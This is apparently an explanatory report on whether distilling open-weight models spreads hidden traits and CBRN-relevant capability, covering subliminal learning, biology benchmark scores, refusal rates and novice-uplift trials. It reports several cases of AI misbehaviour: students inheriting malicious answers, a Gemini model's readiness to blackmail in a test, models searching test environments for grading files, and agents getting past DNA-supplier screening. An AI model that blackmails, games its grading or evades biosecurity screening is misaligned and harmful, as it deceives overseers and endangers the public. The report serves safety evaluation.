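None of the students' training data in that experiment concerned harmful requests. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no meaningful connection to that trait.

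In a well-known experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model with no instruction about owls had no such effect.

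Harmful traits can pass to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They then had it write either numbers or solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of bad behaviour. Students trained on the numbers gave malicious answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, and those trained on the solutions about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

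The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so that both start from the same weights. A toy example shows why. Suppose a network has two weights, and its output for some input unrelated to owls is the first weight plus twice the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, which raises that output by 0.2 + 2 × 0.1, or 0.4. A student that starts from the original weights and is trained to match the new output will raise both weights, the second twice as much as the first, say by 0.04 and 0.08. This moves it part of the way towards preferring owls, although it was trained only on the unrelated input.

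The same holds for any number of weights. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights and J the table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single, sufficiently small step. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the weight that affects its opinion of owls is then a different one, and matching the teacher's numbers moves it in no particular direction.

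In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's fondness for cats or owls corresponds roughly to a single direction in its activations, the intermediate values it computes. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Different models represent the same animal along different directions, and directions taken from the open model OLMo did not help OLMo predict numbers written by Qwen.

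Later work shows that subliminal learning is much weaker, though still possible, when teacher and student do not share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with very small models. Among students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the typical rise was 0.8 points, and far fewer students showed any. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen model that favored cats named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent.

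Skills can pass subliminally too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%, and then had it answer questions unrelated to counting. A copy of the original model trained on those answers reached 59.8%. The student again shared the teacher's base model, and the researchers tried no other kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared base is necessary.

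This is less of a concern for someone who distils a large open-weight model into a small one, because the two models have different numbers of weights and so normally can't have started from the same weights. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to train another version of the same size, as often happens in post-training.

### Traits that pass between different models

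Behaviour can also reach an unrelated student by more ordinary routes, though the evidence for this conflicts. CTGT tested whether an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers would take on its censorship. The student, the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS, was trained on DeepSeek V4 Flash's work in financial reasoning. Yu and colleagues wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair asks about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. Four AI judges from American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship.

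On the 76 political pairs, the teacher scored 45 points higher on the Chinese subject than on its match. The gap was −1.4 points for the student and 0.4 for the untrained GPT-OSS, which is no real difference. The student got better at finance without acquiring any of the teacher's censorship.

CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that customised models are safe, although Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the models CTGT sells to customers do not use Chinese ones. The company published its questions, data and code. A larger problem is that another copy of GPT-OSS, trained only on corrected versions of its own answers, did just as well at finance. DeepSeek may therefore have contributed little to the improvement. Mason-Williams and colleagues similarly found that students of a sham teacher often improved the most. If the student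 learned little from DeepSeek, its lack of censorship is less surprising.

Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) reports the opposite result. Conmy had the Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 general prompts and trained a small Llama model on the answers. He removed the only four prompts that touched on subjects sensitive in China, but the trained Llama still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, such as those about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The untrained Llama denied about 1%, and Qwen itself about 44%. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, the trained Llama's denial rate dropped to around 5%. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content in the remaining data may be responsible for the denials.

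The two experiments differ in at least two ways that could matter. CTGT's data covered only finance, while Conmy's covered a wide range of subjects. CTGT's student had already been post-trained and had settled ways of answering, whereas Conmy's had only been pretrained and had to learn from Qwen how an assistant behaves.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found a similar persistence in the company's own models. The researchers trained a Gemini 3 Flash model that had only been pretrained on answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The student took on the teacher's habit of doubting that the year was 2026 and its readiness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the most relevant prompts, such as those that mentioned a date, hardly helped, but having a different model answer those same prompts got rid of the behaviour. The two Gemini models had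 different starting weights, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, and the researchers don't yet have another.

If refusals spread the way censorship does, a specialist trained on a narrow set of technical answers would probably not pick up its teacher's refusals. It would keep its own base model's refusals, to the extent that they survived fine-tuning.

### From harmless fields to CBRN

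Applying any of these results to CBRN knowledge is an inference, because no public study seems to have distilled a CBRN specialist from an open-weight teacher and measured what it could do. However, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a student can gain hazardous capability from teacher answers that each look harmless.

The inference could be wrong in either direction. Mathematics and finance are unusually well suited to distillation, because a program can check the answers and a student can get far with method alone. CBRN fields depend more on particular facts and practical experience, which distillation transfers poorly or nobody has written down. On the other hand, a student model's pretraining data may have included a good deal of ordinary chemistry and biology, and Tang and Yang's results suggest that distillation is effective at training a student to use knowledge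 it already has. How much of that knowledge a student has beforehand depends on its size and on what its developer left in the pretraining data.

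## How much hazardous capability do open models have today?

A student model can learn hazardous knowledge from its teacher only if the teacher has it, so the risk from distillation depends first on what large open-weight models can do. On written tests of laboratory biology, the leading open models now score well above human experts and fairly close to the best closed models. Much less is known about whether they could guide real laboratory work. The evidence on chemistry is limited, and the main public tests leave out radiological and nuclear knowledge.

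### What the main tests measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover related knowledge that a person would need before reaching the dangerous part, because their writers left out anything too sensitive to publish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers also use WMDP to check whether unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge from a model, has worked.

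Each WMDP question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 62% therefore corresponds to knowing about half the answers, and 78% to knowing about 71%.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for AI developers, is harder to pass by guessing. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct one and no others. With four statements there are 16 possible answers, and with ten there are 1,024. The test concentrates on troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style questions miss this large part of laboratory work. The VCT covers virology methods with dual-use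 potential but excludes overtly hazardous material.

Under this rule, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The all-or-nothing marking also magnifies differences, so a model with more than double the experts' score may be only moderately better at judging any single statement. Suppose every question had six statements and a test-taker's errors were independent. Someone who judged 77% of statements correctly would score about 21%, while someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 57%.

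The SecureBio assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 describes three related tests that SecureBio wrote. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and models must write their answers instead of choosing from a list.

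The organisation also has task-based tests, in which a model works as an agent, writing and running code over many steps. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* presents one of these, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), as a test of what models can do rather than what they know. ABC-Bench tasks include designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot. Another test, ABLE, has agents operate biological AI tools. The work takes place on a computer, so even these tests don't include hands-on laboratory work.

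### Why a high score is weak evidence of practical ability

WMDP is a multiple-choice test, so a model can score highly by picking the right answers from the options listed. To help a beginner in a laboratory, a model has to work without such a list. It must draw out the relevant details, spot a mistake the beginner may not have noticed and explain the remedy to someone who may misunderstand it.

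Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model will look more capable than it is if its training data contained material resembling the test. This is a particular problem for WMDP, whose questions are public. Some tests also have accidental patterns that give answers away. SecureBio wrote VCT-v2, a second version of the VCT, to make such shortcuts harder. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61% on both versions. Its score should have dropped on VCT-v2 if it had relied heavily on shortcuts, so they probably don't explain the VCT results.

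A model that answers most questions correctly can still mislead users when it is wrong. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5, which had outscored every expert who took the VCT. They judged its knowledge solid overall, but it sometimes cited papers that did not support its claims. It also defended one false conclusion until a biologist pointed out the error, which a novice could not have done. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) likewise found that models from mid-2025 had often given wrong advice to participants in a laboratory trial.

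The tests still have some value. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. They found that dual-use biology tests contain many tasks that every model gets right, which therefore can't show which model is better. The remaining hard tasks still separate strong models from weak ones, and recent progress has been concentrated there. Researchers think these hard tasks are also the most relevant to real-world risk, but that link is theoretical.

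A low score on a multiple-choice test is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot recognise the right answer in a list is unlikely to produce it on its own. The leading open-weight models no longer score low enough for these tests to rule out hazardous capability.

### Open-weight scores beside closed ones

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest public comparison of open-weight models. Reflection, an AI company that released its first model, Beam, in November 2026, ran Beam and 12 other open-weight models through SecureBio's tests three times each. The table shows some of the results beside SecureBio's April 2026 scores for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, respectively. All figures are percentages.

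| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight score | Kimi K3 | Beam | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-v2, text questions only | 21.1 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 50.5 | 52.0 | – |
| HPCT | 31 | 61.0 (Beam) | 60.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| MBCT | 33 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 59.3 | 48.5 | 56.2 |
| WCB | 14 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 47.9 | 37.9 | 53.2 |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the HPCT, and the lowest scored 48.3%. The leading open-weight models also scored far above the experts on the other tests. This is the best evidence for the first claim in the chain, that large open-weight models hold hazardous knowledge, although the tests cover knowledge adjacent to weapons, not weapons themselves.

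Small differences in the table mean little. The HPCT has 100 questions, so Beam's lead over Kimi K3 is one question. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is even rougher, because Reflection used a later release of the HPCT than SecureBio had in April and took its WCB marks from a jury of three open-weight models. The GPT-5.5 column has no VCT figure because SecureBio gave that model the original test, including the questions with images, on which it scored 52.0%. The 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra also covers questions with images, so subtracting GLM-5.2's 56.4% from it does not give the gap between the two models.

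Refusals make closed models' scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT, and SecureBio often reports accuracy only on the questions a model answered. SecureBio also usually tests closed models with some safeguards turned off. The results therefore measure a model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it. That gap is much smaller for open-weight models.

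The task-based results are more mixed. On ABC-Bench's DNA design task, three of the open-weight models succeeded on every attempt, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten problems at least once. Another task measures whether an agent can get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Kimi K3 led with 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. With its safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's advanced version of the screening task, which is a separate test.

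Ten problems are too few to rank models reliably, and nobody ordered or made any DNA. Reflection also found that a few models, including Beam, searched their test environment for files that might reveal how they would be graded. They found nothing useful, but an agent that did find such a file could score well without having the ability being tested.

Reflection's only chemistry test was WMDP, on which GLM-5.3 scored highest at 78.2%, followed by Kimi K3 at 77% and Beam at 62.4%. Reflection did not let the models reason before answering, and instead took whichever letter from A to D each model rated most probable. This method measures recall, and the scores could understate the knowledge of models that normally work through problems in writing, since they might do better if allowed to. The scores could also overstate practical ability, because the test is public and multiple-choice.

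### How far open models are behind closed ones

Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between the release of the best open-weight model and that of the first closed model to do equally well. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter on biology and AI, points out that this figure depends on a generous definition of catching up, which requires an open-weight model to beat the older closed one in only 5% of simulated re-samplings of the data. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so open-weight models lag further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale.

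In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, found a longer gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which is a lag of about six months. CAISI combines many tests into one scale, on which a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

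The gap also varies with the kind of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap on GPQA is smaller partly because both scores are close to the maximum. But developers can't train on a private test, so results like these are also a reason to suspect that public scores make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

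There seems to be no published measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions a lead of around four months for closed models but does not say that the figure applies to biology. SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which it calculates in the same way as Epoch AI's general index, so someone could use it to work out a lag. Hacking has had more attention. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on it, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also focused on it.

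The scores in the table give a rough estimate of how long open-weight models take to match GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 scored higher on the MBCT in the summer of 2026 than GPT-5.5 had in April, which suggests a lag of under four months for routine laboratory knowledge. On WCB, none of the open-weight models in Reflection's November comparison had reached GPT-5.5's April score, which suggests a lag of more than six months for rare expert knowledge. These are loose bounds, because the comparison did not include Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and the two organisations marked WCB differently.

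Closed models' progress on the knowledge tests has also become uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on the VCT than OpenAI's previous flagship but did worse on the MBCT and WCB. If closed models are approaching the limit of what these tests can measure, open-weight models will catch up in scores even if they remain less capable.

CAISI estimates that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all added extra safeguards as a precaution. Overall capability is not the same as capability in biology, but it is hard to explain why that caution made sense for closed models in 2025 and does not for open-weight models now.

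### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined misuser could make them. Anyone can train an open-weight model further after downloading it, so an ordinary test of the finished models would not have been enough. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared their performance with that of other models.

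The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, which was itself below the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework for both fields. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and concluded that it might raise the available biological capability slightly but did not advance it substantially. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the models.

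Performing worse than o3 is evidence about a model's absolute risk if OpenAI set the "High" threshold in the right place. Performing about as well as other open-weight models is evidence only about its marginal risk, because all of those models could be dangerous.

OpenAI was also judging its own product, and its estimate of the worst case was limited by the data, tools and ideas its researchers had in 2025. The weights will stay available as those improve. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method remains important. It tested the model that a misuser could build, and a developer who tests only the model it releases will miss part of the risk.

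### What open-weight developers have published since

Reflection's report on Beam is among the most detailed that any open-weight developer has published on biological risk. It includes knowledge tests, task-based tests, refusal tests and a small trial with human participants. The company rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", which under its framework means the model does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

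Beam scored highest of all 13 models on the HPCT, the test closest to dangerous pathogens, and was still rated "Limited" because four others were within one percentage point. The rating is reasonable as a statement about marginal risk. But small additions can accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warned, and a developer that uses only this comparison could keep rating its models "Limited" while the capability of all open-weight models rose.

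Reflection concluded that Beam's chemistry knowledge remains at the level of general, publicly available science. It also had an outside assessment, but its own evidence of Beam's capability came from WMDP, a test that excludes sensitive knowledge and so cannot show that Beam lacks it.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) assessed an open-weight coding model from Meta for chemical and biological risk as well as hacking, although the model was built for software. Other developers have published less. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards or hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

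CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but checked only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. Because a detailed answer may be wrong, these results are evidence of how readily GLM-5.2 complies, but not firm evidence of its capability.

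SecureBio's BioTIER test measures willingness more systematically, with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. When SecureBio ran it on 52 models, the most cautious closed models refused nearly all of the high-risk requests, while the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half. In Reflection's later run, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and the larger gpt-oss model 61.3%, but none of the other ten open-weight models refused more than 35.9%. Most of the capability in the table above is therefore available to anyone who asks plainly, without removing any safeguards.

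### Biological AI tools

Open-weight models include biological AI tools as well as language models. These tools are trained on biological data rather than on a language model's answers, and most are already open, so people can download them directly.

Biological tools also do a different job from language models, which mostly explain, plan and troubleshoot in words, drawing on what people have written. The biological tools make predictions about molecules that may never have existed, so the answers can't be looked up in a textbook. A protein, for example, is a chain of chemical units that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Some tools, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape from the sequence of units. Others, such as ProteinMPNN, propose sequences likely to fold into a chosen shape. Tools trained on genomes can generate long stretches of DNA.

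Researchers have already used such tools to generate a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the review by Bengio and colleagues, calls this the first use of generative AI to design at the scale of a whole genome.

The commentary also gives the review's figures on safeguards:

- 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse.
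- 61.5% of those high-risk tools are fully open.
- 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards at all.

Multiplying the first two figures suggests that about 14% of the highest-performing tools are both fully open and high-risk. The third implies that only about 11 of the 375 have any safeguard. "High potential for misuse" is the assessors' judgement rather than a record of harm, and the percentages may rest on few tools, since 61.5% is what eight out of 13 would give. The lack of safeguards is less surprising given that many of these tools cannot hold a conversation, and so cannot be trained to refuse a request in words, and that most of the 375 may have little potential for misuse.

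Developers have mainly relied on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, but Wei (2025) notes that it is unclear how well this works against somewho later fine-tunes the tool. Some companies instead offer biological design through a website without releasing the weights. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this a middle ground between open and closed. It adds that limited access may make it harder for outsiders to see what a model can do.

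The tools' capabilities are hard to judge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its chemical letters, are enough to solve some of the tests researchers use. A tool can therefore appear to understand biology when it has only picked up a surface pattern. Even when a prediction is good, someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

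Until recently, using biological AI tools well took specialist training, which limited who could misuse them. Language models are lowering that barrier. SecureBio's ABLE test has nine tasks in which an agent plans and carries out protein design with these tools. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on the attempts it did not refuse, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. An open-weight agent with comparable skill and fewer refusals would be more useful to someone seeking to misuse these tools. ABLE scores for current open-weight models would be more informative on this point than more multiple-choice results.

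Agents can also rebuild biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. In another SecureBio test, GPT-6.2 Astra did this with its safeguards removed, and its versions reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the tool. Withholding a tool's weights while publishing the paper therefore gives less protection than before. So far that result comes from a closed model in a form the public cannot use, but open-weight models may soon be able to do the same if they stay only a few months behind.

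## Would a model's knowledge help someone cause harm?

Novices answer hard biology questions much better with an AI model than with the internet alone. In the largest laboratory trial so far, though, those with AI were no more likely to complete the practical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and no public trial has tested a distilled specialist. Most of the evidence is about novices and biology, so it provides little information about trained people or the other CBRN fields.

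### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' screening classifiers were off, so those safeguards did not restrict anyone.

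Participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five stand-in tasks. The instructions set a goal for each task but gave no method, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers' preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

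Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

The interval is wide because few people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18 and made AI look slightly helpful. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

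The result still surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, so even people who do this kind of work underestimated how hard it is for beginners.

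### Signs of a smaller benefit

The other results from the trial are more favourable to AI. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which passes the threshold. However, the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one result would pass by chance. Excluding dropouts also weakens the protection random assignment gives against unfair comparisons.

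Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical similar task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The researchers ran the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. The best reading of the whole trial is still that AI gave a modest benefit. It seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

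The participants' experience helps explain why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right things. Over the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

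The models might have had a larger effect if participants had used them better. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better on the only task where enough people succeeded to make the comparison.

### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect on work that needs no laboratory. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the tests of virology and pathogen knowledge on which open models now outscore experts. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. Participants had the internet, either alone or with several leading models from 2025.

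AI raised their overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each group answered correctly on three of the tests. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

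| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result because a group of only ten people with no scientific background took the written tests, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

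Participants may have contributed little of their own. On most tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using AI, which suggests that the novices sometimes overruled a correct answer or asked the wrong question. AI gave no benefit on a long virology exercise for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already contained much of the information AI would otherwise have helped participants find.

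When people using AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because one made on the first day can waste a week, and a beginner may never find out what went wrong.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A novice can copy a model's answer into a form, but has to carry out its advice by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

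### Other laboratory evidence

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is consistent with some practical benefit from AI, but it was very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an older reasoning model. Three people with AI and one without completed all three days on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

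A difference of one person means very little, and experts helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more useful. An earlier version of the AI system, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version didn't make that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

AISI has reported stronger effects. According to the Transformer news story *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. AISI tested this capability in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

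The first finding is about writing a plan, so it fits with the large gains Zhang and colleagues measured. The second challenges the 2025 trial more directly, but success with AI is evidence of uplift only if people without it do worse, and at Los Alamos most of the people without AI also finished.

### Planning studies across the four fields

Other researchers have asked people to plan an attack on paper and had experts judge the plans. The early studies found little benefit from using a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over using the internet alone. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in how workable the plans were with or without a model.

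The largest study of this kind, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The study, by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants without specialist training. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with a pre-release model on the second. Another group planned only without the model, and a third planned only with it. This let the researchers measure separately whether AI helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

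Uplift counted as "material" only if both kinds of help were statistically significant and each raised a score by at least 10% of its scale. Only the radiological plans met that standard. In chemistry, experts rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better, yet the model gave no material uplift. Expert-quality advice does not help much if people can already find what they need elsewhere, or if the advice does not address the hard part of the plan.

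The radiological result matters because the field gets so little public study. It does not show that anyone could have carried out the plans, because the experts only estimated the plans' chances of success. The nuclear exercise did not cover building a weapon. Amazon later trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content moderation system. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Only the training would stay with the weights if someone downloaded them.

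Reflection's trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, is the only human study here that tested open-weight models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a hazardous biological project using either Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

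Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores support the view that a novice with an open-weight model usually fails even at planning. But the trial had no group with only the internet, so it could not measure uplift, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. The one high score also matters because the danger comes from the rare user who does unusually well, even if an average over ten people may be reassuring about a typical user.

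### Who might use a model

Novices are the easiest people to study. They are also the group that would need the most help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares four kinds of actor:

- Lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack practical skill.
- Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can put new information to more use.
- Insiders at a laboratory may already have access and authorisation, which makes a model's safeguards less relevant.
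- States gain least in relative terms, because they have specialists already, but a small improvement to a large programme could still matter.

Someone with basic university training may gain more from a model than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. An expert would mostly gain speed and help with neighbouring fields. These expectations are reasonable, but no public laboratory trial seems to have tested them on trained people, groups or states.

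In an account published by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, one of the 2025 trial's senior authors explains that the trial tested only whether AI enables a novice to do laboratory work they otherwise could not. Studying expert teams would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score work on something new. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running.

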